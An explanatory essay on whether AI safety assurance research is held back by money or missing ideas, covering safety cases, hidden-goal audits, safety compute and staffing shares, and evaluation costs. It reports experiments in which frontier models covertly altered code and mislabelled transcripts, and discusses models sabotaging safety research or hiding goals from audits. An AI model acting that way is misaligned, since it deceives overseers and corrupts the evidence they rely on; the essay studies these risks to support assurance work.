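# Is AI safety assurance research limited by funding or by missing ideas?

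## What safety assurance is and how a legal mandate could redirect research

AI safety assurance means evidence and argument strong enough to justify confidence that an AI system will not cause a specified serious harm in a given use. Engineers have built up such evidence for aircraft, nuclear reactors and chemical plants over decades. The companies that develop frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day) have only started trying to do the same, and some AI bills now under discussion would legally require them to.

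A duty of this kind would direct money to assurance research, because a company that may not release its next model until it has shown the model to be safe has a strong reason to pay for research into ways of showing it. It is much less clear whether the research would succeed. Some people in the field think that assurance work lacks money and computing power and would advance quickly with more of both. Others think that nobody yet has the concepts needed to justify a strong safety claim, so a bigger budget would mostly buy more of the existing tests. Still others think the shortage is of experienced researchers, who take years to train whatever the budget.

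### What a developer would have to show

One example is the claim that a model will not sabotage the code it writes or the experiments it runs for a company. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published its reasoning on this claim several times, beginning with a pilot report on Claude Opus 4 that it completed in October 2025 (Anthropic, 2025).

The claim must be more specific before anyone can collect evidence for it. For a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic described the threat as a model with powerful access inside an organisation using that access, on its own initiative, to exploit, manipulate or tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions. Doing so would make serious harm more likely later on. Anthropic's example is a model that alters the results of AI safety research, which would be especially troublesome because the developer would then rely on those results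 when judging the next model.

Such a claim usually takes the form of a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. Safety cases were formally introduced in Britain's nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into scope, objectives, arguments and evidence, and presumes that a system is unsafe until the argument shows otherwise.

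The scope of the sabotage claim would specify the model, the access it has, the safeguards around it and the period for which the argument holds. Models change after release as users find better prompts and developers add training, so Buhl and colleagues allow for a year of such improvement in their worked sketch and require a new case once the model improves beyond that allowance.

The objective states how unlikely the harm has to be. In the same sketch, which Buhl and colleagues offer only as an illustration, a system poses unacceptable risk if its yearly chance of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths is one in ten million or more. If n independent trials produce no failures, a statistician can say with 95 percent confidence only that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing a rate below one in ten million a year by observation alone would therefore take about thirty million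 years without such an event, so the assurance has to come mostly from the argument.

The simplest argument is that the model could not do the harm even if it tried. This gets harder to defend as models improve, and it is harder still for a model like Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic's own staff use heavily for coding. The developer then has to argue that safeguards would stop the sabotage, or that the model would not attempt it. Anthropic used both arguments in its February 2026 report on Opus 4.6, citing internal monitoring and security controls as well as audits for dangerous goals. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed that report and restated Anthropic's general claims. These include that Anthropic's standard training is relatively unlikely to produce a model with dangerous, coherent, misaligned goals; that its assessment found no evidence of such goals in Opus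 4.6; and that the model is very unlikely to be able to hide them from such an assessment.

A developer needs to know how often its assessment catches a model that is hiding bad goals in order to pass, because a clean result is reassuring only if such a model would probably have failed. Suppose, for illustration, that one in a hundred models trained this way had bad goals. If the assessment would catch nine in ten of those, a clean result lowers the chance that this model has them from 1 percent to about 0.1 percent. If it would catch only one in ten, the chance falls only to about 0.9 percent, and the developer has learned almost nothing.

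Assurance methods are techniques that each supply part of the evidence. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview illustrates the range. It covers patterns of use, experience with earlier models, monitoring of the training process, and attempts to defeat that monitoring. Anthropic also assessed the abilities a model would need for concealment, such as reasoning opaquely and keeping secrets.

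Some evidence points the other way. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues placed frontier models in simulated high-stakes jobs and describe cases in which the models covertly changed code, or mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened downstream. These experimental scenarios don't show how often this happens in ordinary use, but they do rule out the simplest version of the claim, that such models never do this.

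Anthropic judged the overall risk from Opus 4.6 to be "very low but not negligible". METR reviewed an unredacted copy of Anthropic's report and judged that it mostly represented the evidence clearly. By August 2026, Anthropic had raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", as the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes. These ratings may well be sound, but they are expert judgements expressed in words, so a regulator could not compare them with a numerical threshold such as one in ten million.

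OpenAI acknowledges the same gap. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, posted in September 2026, described safety cases as an aspiration and said they would be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unplanned complexity. By November OpenAI had introduced safety cases into its own process, but its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) still says the company cannot fully rely on alignment, the model's disposition to behave as intended, to prevent harm.

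Feakins and colleagues make a more basic complaint from safety engineering, arguing that AI developers have borrowed the name of the safety case but left out much of the practice. A traditional safety case begins with the design and continues until the system is retired, whereas the AI versions mostly justify release once the model exists. They point out that an aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and that test flights without a crash are only one part of the case. Some of the remedy is ordinary discipline that a company could fund now. But aircraft designers know which decisions make a wing less likely to fail, while for AI models with much more dangerous capabilities, Buhl and colleagues write that "we do not yet know how to reliably assure the safety of such systems" and call for significant research into new techniques.

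### The chain from requirement to compliance

Regulation that sets a requirement existing technology cannot meet, so that firms must develop what is missing, goes by the name of technology-forcing. The standard example is the US Clean Air Act of 1970, with its limits on car exhaust. A law that demanded strong assurance from frontier developers would belong to the same family, and it would rely on a chain of causes:

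requirement → fear of losing the market → research money → new method → compliance

Drug regulation best illustrates how the early links work. *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Carpenter, 2024) defines approval regulation as required experiments combined with a veto. The firm must test its product before selling it, and the regulator uses the results to decide whether the firm may sell. The regulator probably sets a higher bar than the firm would set for itself, so the firm runs more experiments than it otherwise would. Drug companies also earn more from their newest products than from old ones, so even a profitable company needs to keep the regulator's trust. Carpenter notes that the main expense is the experiments, not the agency's decision.

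AI developers depend on their next product in a similar way, and a law would ease one worry, that voluntary caution will put them behind rivals. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that when OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits in November 2026, it cited the competitive disadvantage of having paused training of its most capable models on its own. A rule that binds every rival removes much of that disadvantage. It seems reasonable to expect a credible requirement to produce a mandate-driven surge, a fast rise in research money, computing power and staff caused by a legal requirement.

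It is disputed whether more money would produce better methods. Carpenter observes that the harms in drug regulation are mostly known and countable. Regulators worry about liver damage, for example, and have established measurements and probability models for it. Much of what people fear from frontier AI has no such measurements or models, and Carpenter speaks of Knightian uncertainty, in which nobody can put trustworthy probabilities on the outcomes. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, 2025) goes further, arguing that tests of deep-learning systems lack any causal theory connecting results to later behaviour. Yet Carpenter's history also offers supporters of a mandate some encouragement. The US Food and Drug Administration's standards developed alongside pharmacology and experimental technique, so the regulator did not have to wait for a finished science.

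The sabotage claim shows what the two sides disagree about. Researchers can deliberately train models to have hidden goals, give them to auditors who do not know which models are which, and count how many the auditors catch. Money can pay for the staff and the large amount of computing this takes. It is harder to learn from more trials of the same sort whether the catch rate also holds for goals that arise by accident in a more capable model. That may require a missing idea, meaning a concept, theory or measure without which nobody can justify an assurance claim, however many known tests they run. Or a clever enough series of affordable experiments may settle it.

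Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that ignorance about AI risks is a reason to regulate, since unregulated firms disclose selectively and study what is easy to measure. Their argument is strongest for what they call process regulation, which governs how developers work. A company can meet a duty to test and report by spending enough, but it can meet a duty to show that risk is below a stated limit only if a method for doing so exists.

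Developers can still appear to comply with the mandate even if research produces no method for assuring safety. Safety engineers use the term "paper safety" for a safety case that has become a bureaucratic exercise, confirming what everyone had already decided. Buhl and colleagues concede that reviewing a safety case involves judgement and that inadequate ones might sometimes pass. The number of approved models would therefore be weak evidence of whether the research funding had worked.

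### What "limited by funding" can mean

People mean different things when they call assurance research limited by funding. Often they mean that researchers know which experiments they want to run, but there is too little money in total to pay for the computing or the salaries. In that case, a larger budget would help directly.

The complaint can also be that funding goes to the wrong work. A developer whose total safety budget is ample could spend generously on running established capability tests before each release, but very little on working out how to argue that its models are safe once they exceed those tests' danger thresholds. A mandate might make this worse because, as Buhl and colleagues point out, specific rules give developers no incentive to develop safety practices beyond those the rules require.

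Finally, researchers may have money but lack access to the models or expertise they need. An outside group with a large grant still cannot study the inside of a model that its developer keeps closed. METR could check Anthropic's full report because Anthropic chose to share it. Buhl and colleagues note that expertise is concentrated in the frontier companies, and that some of it is tacit and therefore hard to pass on even where the law requires information sharing. Access rules and training programmes would help more in these cases than a bigger grant.

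### A worked example of research output

How much research output would grow with more money is disputed, and the size of the effect matters a great deal. It can be measured by the elasticity of research output, the percentage rise in output for a one percent rise in money. With a constant elasticity of 0.5, ten times the money gives 3.2 times the output, but with an elasticity of 0.1 it gives only 1.3 times.

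That version treats money as the only input. Now let output need ideas as well, with I for the stock of usable ideas, also 1 today:

Y = 1/(0.5/R + 0.5/I)

In this formula, neither input can fully replace the other. Ten times the money with the same ideas gives 1/(0.05 + 0.5), or about 1.8 times the output. Even with unlimited money, the first term only falls to zero, so output can't exceed 1/0.5, or twice its starting level.

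| Money (R) | Ideas (I) | Output (Y) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 1 | 1.98 |
| 10 | 2 | 3.3 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 |

These numbers illustrate and are not estimates. Nobody has a unit for ideas, and real ones tend to arrive in lumps.

The formula gives a precise meaning to "binding constraint": the input whose increase would raise output most, while adding more of the others would do little. At the starting point neither money nor ideas binds, since a small increase in either helps equally. After a tenfold increase in money, doubling the money again adds about 5 percent to output, while doubling the ideas adds about 83 percent. The same field can therefore be short of money before a mandate and short of ideas a few years into it. A researcher who reports today that extra funding would help may be right, but that doesn't tell us much about the effect of ten times the funding.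 A field that starts out short of money relative to ideas gains more from the same increase. If money begins at 0.1 and ideas at 1, a tenfold increase in money multiplies output by 5.5.

These calculations hold ideas fixed while money grows, but the two sides dispute whether more money would bring more ideas. Money pays for people to try unpromising directions, and for the failed experiments that sometimes show where a theory went wrong. If ideas grew as the square root of money, ten times the money would bring 3.2 times the ideas, and output would be 4.8 times as high instead of 1.8. If the pace of new ideas didn't depend on spending, more money could at most double output until new ideas arrived.

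## How spending and staffing on safety compare with capability research

How far new money would go depends on how much assurance research already gets, and nobody publishes that figure. Outsiders rely on partial counts of safety research, the wider field that also includes work on making AI systems less likely to cause harm. These counts measure people, computing power, dollars or published papers. The counts of people and computing power suggest that safety research is small compared with capability research, which aims to make AI systems more capable. The size of the gap depends heavily on what each count includes.

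### People

The most detailed public headcount, from September 2025, gives about 600 full-time equivalents (two half-time researchers count as one) in technical safety research and about 500 in non-technical work such as policy, governance and advocacy. The same author's 2022 estimates were 300 and 100. For the 2025 count, the author found organisations through web searches and an AI research tool, visited their websites, and estimated how many people at each worked on safety.

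The laboratories account for only 90 of the 620 people in the unrounded technical total, with 40 at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 5 at Meta. These figures are outsiders' guesses. All 40 of Anthropic's people are listed under interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, because the list allows only one category per organisation. But Anthropic also has staff who audit models for dangerous goals and write its risk reports.

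University staff are the other large gap. The count leaves out researchers who work on safety but belong to no group with safety in its name, as well as many Chinese institutes. It lists 10 people at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a university group, but one of the center's members estimated about 18. Other entries are too high. The non-technical list includes 25 people at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, but someone who works there thought that perhaps a quarter of them did relevant work. The missing academics probably outweigh the excess, so the true technical total in 2025 was likely above 600.

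The same list can be used to roughly separate assurance from other safety research. It has three organisations under evaluations, which test what models can do or tend to do: the UK's AI Security Institute with 50 people, METR with 31 and Apollo Research with 19. Together they have 100 people, or 16 percent of the technical total. Interpretability, monitoring of models' written reasoning, provable safety, and AI control (safeguards meant to hold even if a model has bad goals) could also supply assurance evidence, and including them raises the count to almost 240, a little under 40 percent. The larger count is generous, since plenty of interpretability research is not meant to support a safety claim. Even so, the people who could supply assurance methods in 2025 probably numbered in the hundreds.

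In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, a March column about the companies, Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson (2026) wrote that the people focused on making AI safe "might fit on a single transatlantic flight". A large airliner holds a few hundred passengers, so her estimate, which she called rough, is compatible with the earlier count of 90 laboratory staff or with several times as many. She also compared investment in safety roles to a rounding error beside the money for more powerful systems.

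A proper ratio would also need the number of capability researchers, for which the public evidence is worse. The newsletter thezvi, citing Anthropic's share prospectus, gives a total staff of about 5,300 at the end of September 2026. Dividing the 40 safety researchers by this total would not reliably show what share of Anthropic works on safety, even though the result is less than 1 percent. The count of 40 is a year older, the company was growing fast, and the 5,300 includes employees who do no research.

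Job titles are a poor guide to safety staffing when the same engineer works on both training runs and safety tests. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose that companies track how researchers spend their time and what share of research spending goes to capital instead of labour. Time records would settle some of the arguments about staffing, provided companies agreed on which work counts as safety.

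### Computing power

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, covers how the company uses its computing power, among other measures. During a sample week in July, about 6 percent of the compute Anthropic used for AI research went to safety work, according to a Reuters report in The Business Times, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. The safety share was about 12 percent for research that AI itself carried out.

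The 12 percent is safety's share of the compute used for AI-driven research, while the 6 percent is its share of the compute used for all AI research, so the two can't be added or treated as a range. If AI-driven research is simply a part of all AI research, it can't have used much more than half of the compute, because 12 percent of half is already 6 percent of the whole. If it used a quarter, for example, safety would have taken 12 percent of that quarter and 4 percent of the remainder. On this reading, safety had a larger share of the AI-driven work than of the rest, but the reason isn't clear from the percentages.

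Anthropic described the figures as conservative because it had counted compute as capability work if the compute advanced safety and capability equally. A lot of compute could fall into that category. For example, training a model to follow instructions more reliably may make it both safer and easier to sell. Some assurance work could also reasonably be counted as either safety or capability work. A team may test a model for dangerous abilities to find out whether it has crossed a threshold, while colleagues use the results to decide what the next model should learn.

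Bloomberg and Reuters describe the 6 percent differently. Ghaffary wrote in the Bloomberg report *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that between 6 and 12 percent of computing resources went to "safety monitoring", while Reuters called it "safety work". Monitoring in the narrow sense means checking what AI agents do as they work. Anthropic does a lot of this, screening every action of about 30,000 agents on its main internal platform before it goes ahead. Such screening is mostly a routine part of using agents and would produce few new assurance methods. But Anthropic measured oversight of agents separately from the allocation of compute, so Reuters' wording is probably more accurate. Neither report separates assurance research from other safety work.

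Anthropic also cautioned that some safety research depends more on human expertise than on computing power, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. Measuring such research by its share of compute would understate its size.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes rules for this kind of accounting. Each company would log all its workloads, sort them into capability and non-capability work, and publish the totals for an outside auditor to check. The rules are meant to verify a slowdown in AI development, so work that improves capabilities counts as capability compute even when it also helps safety. Dean and Larsen admit that a crisp definition is hard to give and that there are many edge cases.

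Their example of a disclosure, which uses invented numbers, shows how far definitions alone can move the result. Capability research takes 64 percent of all compute, non-capability research takes 4 percent, and safeguard classifiers, which check customers' requests for misuse, take another 4 percent. The rest serves customers or sits idle. The company could truthfully report that 4 percent of its compute goes to non-capability research. It could just as truthfully report 6 percent, by dividing by research compute alone, or 11 percent, by also counting the classifiers as safety and adding them to both the safety compute and the total.

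Auditing would not remove the difficulty. Dean and Larsen think that robust auditing could keep the error to about 6 percent even if companies tried hard to manipulate the figures. If they mean 6 percent of total compute, the possible error is larger than the entire 4 percent allotted to non-capability research in their own example. An audit that accurate might catch a company secretly continuing a large training programme, but it could be too imprecise to measure a small safety budget.

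### Dollars

Anthropic's planned share sale has made some of its costs public, but a draft of the prospectus that Reuters reviewed in September gave no amount for safety research. Anthropic told prospective investors that the returns on its safety investments were unclear, and that safety research competes with model development for limited compute, money and skilled researchers, The Indian Express reported. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* adds that the company called the work "resource-intensive" without giving a figure.

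The public version, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), followed on 26 October. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* divides the company's main costs into serving customers, research and development, and sales and marketing, so safety research has no line of its own. The article does give enough to estimate one part of the cost. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Subtracting $2.38 billion for serving paying customers, and at most $0.64 billion for free access to Claude, leaves at least $5.93 billion for training, research and internal use. Applying the July percentage gives:

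0.06 × $5.93 billion ≈ $0.36 billion

It is reasonable to trust only the order of magnitude of this result, a few hundred million dollars in half a year. The sample week came after the half-year had ended, and a single week can include or miss a large training run. The $5.93 billion is a press estimate that includes staff using Claude for ordinary office work, whereas Anthropic's 6 percent is a share of research compute. If a fifth of the money went on internal use unrelated to research, safety compute would come to about $0.28 billion. Anthropic also runs chips from several suppliers at different prices, so 6 percent of the computing may not be 6 percent of the cost. The calculation leaves out salaries.

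Such totals need caution. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI, estimated Anthropic's 2025 expenses at $9.7 billion from projections reported in the press. The draft prospectus gave operating expenses of $12.65 billion, about 30 percent more, including $7.33 billion for compute and infrastructure. Part of the gap may come from what each total includes. Epoch AI also could not separate out Anthropic's staff costs, which would include spending on safety researchers.

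The estimate for early 2026 can produce very different ratios. The table below counts the whole $5.93 billion as research compute and, purely for illustration, counts a tenth of it as serving safety and capability equally.

| Counted as safety | Compared with | Safety share |
|---|---|---|
| Reported safety work, $0.36 billion | Training, research and internal use, $5.93 billion | 6% |
| Reported safety work plus half the dual-purpose work | Training, research and internal use | 11% |
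| Reported safety work plus all the dual-purpose work | Training, research and internal use | 16% |
| Reported safety work | Whole compute bill, $8.95 billion | 4% |
| Reported safety work at a yearly rate, $0.71 billion | Yearly cost of the five largest compute deals, $103 billion | 0.7% |

Comparing safety research with data-centre contracts gives the largest ratio, but it is the least useful comparison. The $103 billion is Tom's Hardware's estimate of the average yearly cost once suppliers have delivered all the capacity. Much of that capacity will arrive years from now, when Anthropic's safety budget will also have changed. The same chips will also serve customers, and some will run safety experiments. A fair comparison would count the capacity used to train and test more capable models, because that research depends on it, but would leave out capacity used for other purposes, such as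 running a coding service for paying customers.

Total spending on AI data centres is also a poor baseline for judging how companies divide their research effort between safety and capabilities. Epoch AI concludes that most of the world's AI compute probably does not go to frontier developers, so most of that spending is probably unrelated to their research.

### Grants and donations

Private donors have funded much of the AI safety work done outside the companies. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of tech culture and critic of what she calls the "AI doom" movement, has traced the movement's funding to a small circle of wealthy people. They include Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, Skype's Jaan Tallinn, Ethereum's Vitalik Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the exchange FTX. Fortune (2025) reported that she counted more than $1 billion for efforts to study or mitigate existential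 risk from AI.

The phrase "study or mitigate" covers more than research. Weiss-Blatt describes a network of hundreds of groups that promote strict regulation or a moratorium, and she includes think tanks and other nonprofits. That scope is sensible for measuring a movement's political weight, but it is too broad for measuring research money, because a grant for a new auditing technique and a grant for a lobbying campaign count equally.

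The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that over the past decade, tech donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars on nonprofits and on grants meant to persuade elite institutions to take the risk seriously. This money also created a pipeline into AI laboratories, universities, think tanks and the federal government, so some of it may have helped research indirectly. More recently, advocates have paid for online videos. The campaign group ControlAI sponsored an episode of the science channel SciShow that drew 1.8 million views. Such videos may help bring about a mandate, but they do not add assurance methods.

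Even taken at face value, the donors' total is small compared with the companies' costs. If the estimate for Anthropic is roughly right, the company spends as much on safety compute in about a year and a half as Weiss-Blatt attributed to all those donors together. Most of the money for large safety experiments is therefore probably inside the companies, and independent groups can't use it unless a developer shares it. Donations could grow if Anthropic's staff sell shares they have pledged to charity.

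For governments, headcount is a better guide than grant totals. In the September 2025 lists, the UK's AI Security Institute has 75 people across technical and non-technical work, the European AI Office has 50, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has 10. The UK institute's 50 technical staff made it the largest entry on the technical list, ahead of Anthropic's 40. It may not have been larger in fact, because outsiders can learn little about staffing inside a company.

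### Publications

Published research is easier to count than salaries or chips. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (January 2026) tested a common belief in the safety community that Anthropic devotes the largest share of its resources to making AI go well, with Google DeepMind and OpenAI some way behind. The author collected the titles and dates of the companies' research outputs and had a Gemini model estimate the probability that each was about safety, capabilities, or something else. The author then rounded each safety probability to a yes or no and fitted a curve for each company to show how the safety share changed over time.

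Classifying papers by title works best when the title makes the subject obvious. A paper on making a model more reliable might get a 45 percent chance of being about safety, which would be rounded to zero. The companies also publish in different ways. The count used an index of papers for DeepMind, but for OpenAI and Anthropic it used posts the companies had chosen to put on their websites. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* therefore advises readers to discount the difference between DeepMind and the other two, and considers DeepMind's share the better reflection of how researchers there spend their time.

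Secrecy is a bigger problem for comparisons based on publication counts. A company has good commercial reasons to keep a better training method secret and fewer reasons to hide a safety result. Suppose it devotes 10 percent of its research projects to safety and publishes half of those, but publishes only a tenth of its capability projects. Out of 100 projects, 5 safety papers and 9 capability papers would appear, and safety would seem to be 36 percent of the company's research. A high share of safety publications can therefore coexist with a low share of people or compute, and it reflects what the company is willing to disclose more than what it spends on safety. Publication share is an even worse measure of assurance research, since one careful study of how often audits fail may be more useful to a regulator than a dozen papers listing ways to make a model misbehave.

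### Why a small share does not show that money is the limit

A shortage of money, of experienced people or of ideas would leave the same 6 percent in the accounts.

The mix of inputs matters as well. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, describes software research as a combination of labour and compute in which each is only as useful as the other allows. Without compute, researchers can't find out which of their ideas work, and without researchers there is nothing worth running. He uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt in which progress is proportional to:

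labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

Under this formula, a developer that wanted the most progress per dollar would spend 55 percent of its research budget on people and 45 percent on compute. If safety research relied more on people, with exponents of 0.8 for people and 0.2 for compute, its best split would be 80 percent people and 20 percent compute. These exponents are invented, but they fit Anthropic's caveat about human expertise. With budgets of $100 for capability research and $10 for safety research, capability research would spend $45 on compute and safety research would spend $2. Safety research would then have 9 percent of the total money and 13 percent of the spending on people, but only 4 percent of the spending on compute.

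The 4 percent share could reflect a serious shortage of compute or a sensible division of the budget, depending on exponents that nobody has measured for assurance research. In this example, doubling safety researchers' compute would raise their output by about 15 percent, while doubling their labour would raise it by about 74 percent. With the capability exponents, doubling compute would add about 37 percent. Greenblatt's formula also has no term for ideas. Under it, doubling both labour and compute always doubles output, which people who think assurance lacks ideas would deny.

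Changes over time would be more informative than the share in any one week. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's spending on compute for training, research and internal use rose from $1.20 billion in the first half of 2025 to $5.93 billion a year later. If safety received 6 percent of it in both periods, spending on safety compute grew from about $0.07 billion to $0.36 billion. A fivefold increase in a year is close to what a mandate might bring, and a researcher could ask whether Anthropic's safety claims became much better supported as a result. But nobody outside the company knows whether the 2025 share was 6 percent, and there is no agreed measure of assurance output to compare with the spending.

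The ratio matters for whether assurance research keeps up, because each more capable model can make some of the old evidence obsolete. If capability research gets about fifteen times the compute, as the reported split implies, assurance researchers may fall behind even while their own results improve. Chan and colleagues want to measure this directly by tracking whether automation speeds up capabilities more than safety. A developer could narrow such a gap by spending more on assurance or by slowing capability research, and slowing capability research would work even if extra assurance money bought very little.

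## The case that money and compute are the limit

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, released in 2023 by Bengio, Hinton and 23 colleagues and published in its final form in *Science* in May 2024, made the best-known demand for a larger safety share. It called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use, and described that share as comparable to what goes to capabilities. If safety got a third and capability research got everything else, safety would receive half as much as capabilities, compared with roughly a fifteenth as much on Anthropic's July figures.

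They reasoned that more research might make progress because comparatively little had been done on many of the open problems. They cited estimates that only 1 to 3 percent of AI publications were about safety. But some problems, such as making models honest or understanding their inner workings, need breakthroughs, and the authors did not know whether technical work could solve them in time. The case for money is stronger for other work they listed, such as better tests for dangerous capabilities and better ways of estimating risk, which would help regulators without solving those problems.

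People who think money and compute are the limit argue that researchers can already list assurance work worth doing. Much of it is expensive, they say, because it takes a lot of computing or a lot of skilled people's time. A developer that pays for it gets only a small part of the benefit, so the work goes undone. If they are right, a mandate should produce results fairly quickly.

### Why a developer might not pay

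The claim about incentives is ordinary economics. Let B be the total value of a study to everyone, s the share of that value the developer keeps, and C the cost. A developer that looks only at its own accounts pays when:

s × B > C

Suppose a $2 million study would reduce the expected harm from a model by $20 million, and the developer would bear 5 percent of that harm through lawsuits and lost customers. The study is worth only $1 million to the developer, so the developer doesn't fund it, although society would gain ten times the cost. If a law requires the study before the developer can release a model that will earn $500 million, the developer pays for it at once.

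Competition makes s smaller, because when one developer spends money on a study, a rival can spend the same amount on a better model. Bengio and colleagues warned that companies might cut corners on safety to gain an edge, then keep the rewards while society deals with the consequences. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites economic models of why racing developers may neglect safety.

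Nobody has measured s, but it can't be zero, since developers fund audits and risk reports. The argument therefore predicts some spending, but too little, which is hard to check without knowing how much would be enough. A more practical test is to find out what particular pieces of work cost and whether anyone has funded them.

### What it costs to time an expert

The best-documented example is METR's "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, estimated it by fitting this curve to each model's results:

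P(success) = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the human time for a task, h is the model's time horizon, β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the S-shaped logistic function, which equals one half when t equals h. Every task needs a value of t, and the reliable way to get one is to pay professionals to do the task and time them.

Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 timed attempts by people, which took 2,529 hours. They still had to rely on researchers' estimates of how long 21 of their 169 tasks would take. Only successful attempts gave a usable time, and 286 of the 558 attempts at the longer tasks succeeded, so METR paid for about two attempts at these tasks for each measurement.

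Long tasks have since become more important and measured times scarcer. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, released in January 2026, raised the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31, compared with 6 of the earlier 14. For tasks without a reliable time, it uses experts' estimates or times from its own quality checks, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

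Estimates of how long tasks take can be wrong for mundane reasons. One task contributor, abstractapplic (2025), reports in *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* that nobody successfully completed their task under METR's timing. METR then based its estimate mainly on the hours reported by the contributor's own tester, and both the contributor and the tester earned more if that number was higher. The dataset listed the easy version at 18 hours and the hard version at 10. Dropping all the estimated tasks barely changed the overall trend, and abstractapplic suggested this might be because most of them were so hard that no model solved them. If so, errors in the estimates may matter more now that the newest models solve most of the long tasks.

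In reply to the post, Kwa said that METR had made as few tasks as it could because good ones are very expensive to create, and that it had already spent over $150,000 on timing people. If that sum covers the same 2,529 hours, it comes to about $59 an hour. This is consistent with *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), which reports a minimum of $50 an hour and calculates that timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000.

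Specialists can cost more. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) recruited 24 experts for *TasteVal*, a test of how well models design machine-learning experiments, and priced their labour at $119 an hour. The average expert run cost $9,123, about 32 times as much as a run by the best model. If each expert made one run, the human comparison cost about $219,000 for eight tasks. *ABC-Bench* (2026), which tests AI agents on biology relevant to biosecurity, paid PhD-level biologists $200 for each finished task, with a limit of five hours, which is $40 an hour for anyone who used all the time.

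The table applies the two better-documented hourly rates to a set of 20 tasks. It assumes two successful timings per task, a 50% success rate, and failed attempts that last as long as successful ones.

| Length of each task | Paid hours | Cost at $59 an hour | Cost at $119 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 640 | $38,000 | $76,000 |
| 40 hours | 3,200 | $189,000 | $381,000 |
| 160 hours | 12,800 | $755,000 | $1,523,000 |

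Two timings per task is a low standard. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, warns that small samples of experts give noisy comparisons and recommends calculating the required sample size in advance.

Even so, these sums are modest for a company that spends billions on computing, though they can be prohibitive for smaller groups. *WeirdML Time Horizons* relied on language models to guess how long people would take to solve the tasks in a machine-learning benchmark, because its author could not afford to pay people to solve them. In that case, a lack of money clearly prevented a measurement that someone already knew how to make. It is less clear that money explains METR's missing times, because Lee doubts that experienced programmers would take on tasks lasting several weeks at all. Many would have to leave their jobs to do it.

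### What the extra money would buy

More tasks give narrower estimates. METR's January update reduced the upper end of the range for Claude Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. A safety claim depends on the upper end, which bounds how capable the model might be. The newer Claude Opus 4.6 had a range of 5 to 66 hours, and METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could move its central estimate from about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20.

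Cost also affects how realistic the tests are. Very few of METR's tasks can be ruined by a single mistake, and Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's explanation that this was partly to reduce the cost of timing people. People fail more of the paid attempts at such tasks. But a model with access to a company's systems may well face situations where one mistake does serious damage, so the tests leave out some of the conditions that matter most.

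More computing and labour would improve audits for hidden goals. Suppose researchers train 10 models to conceal a goal, and auditors catch 9 of them. The 95 percent confidence interval for the auditors' true catch rate is about 56 to 99.7 percent. If they catch 90 out of 100, the interval is about 82 to 95 percent. Assume, as before, that one in a hundred ordinary models has bad goals. A clean audit then reduces the chance that a model has bad goals from 1 percent to 0.44 percent using the small trial's lower bound, or to 0.18 percent using the large trial's. This improvement requires ninety more trained models and much more of the auditors' time, but no new idea. The gain is smaller if the hundred models are much alike.

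### Repeating results and getting access to models

A regulator would want someone other than the developer to repeat an important result. One indication of the cost comes from *PaperBench* (2025), which tests whether AI agents can replicate published papers from AI research in general. It estimates that a person needs 12 hours to grade one attempt, which comes to $1,200 at an assumed $100 an hour. At that rate, grading three attempts at each of 20 audit results would cost $72,000, not including the cost of running the experiments.

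Repeating a measurement can change the result considerably. When METR remeasured models with its new tasks, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 percent and its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 57 and 35 percent. It remeasured only 14 of 33 models. Of the other 19, some were too far from the frontier to matter much, some needed changes to the software that runs them, and some were no longer publicly available.

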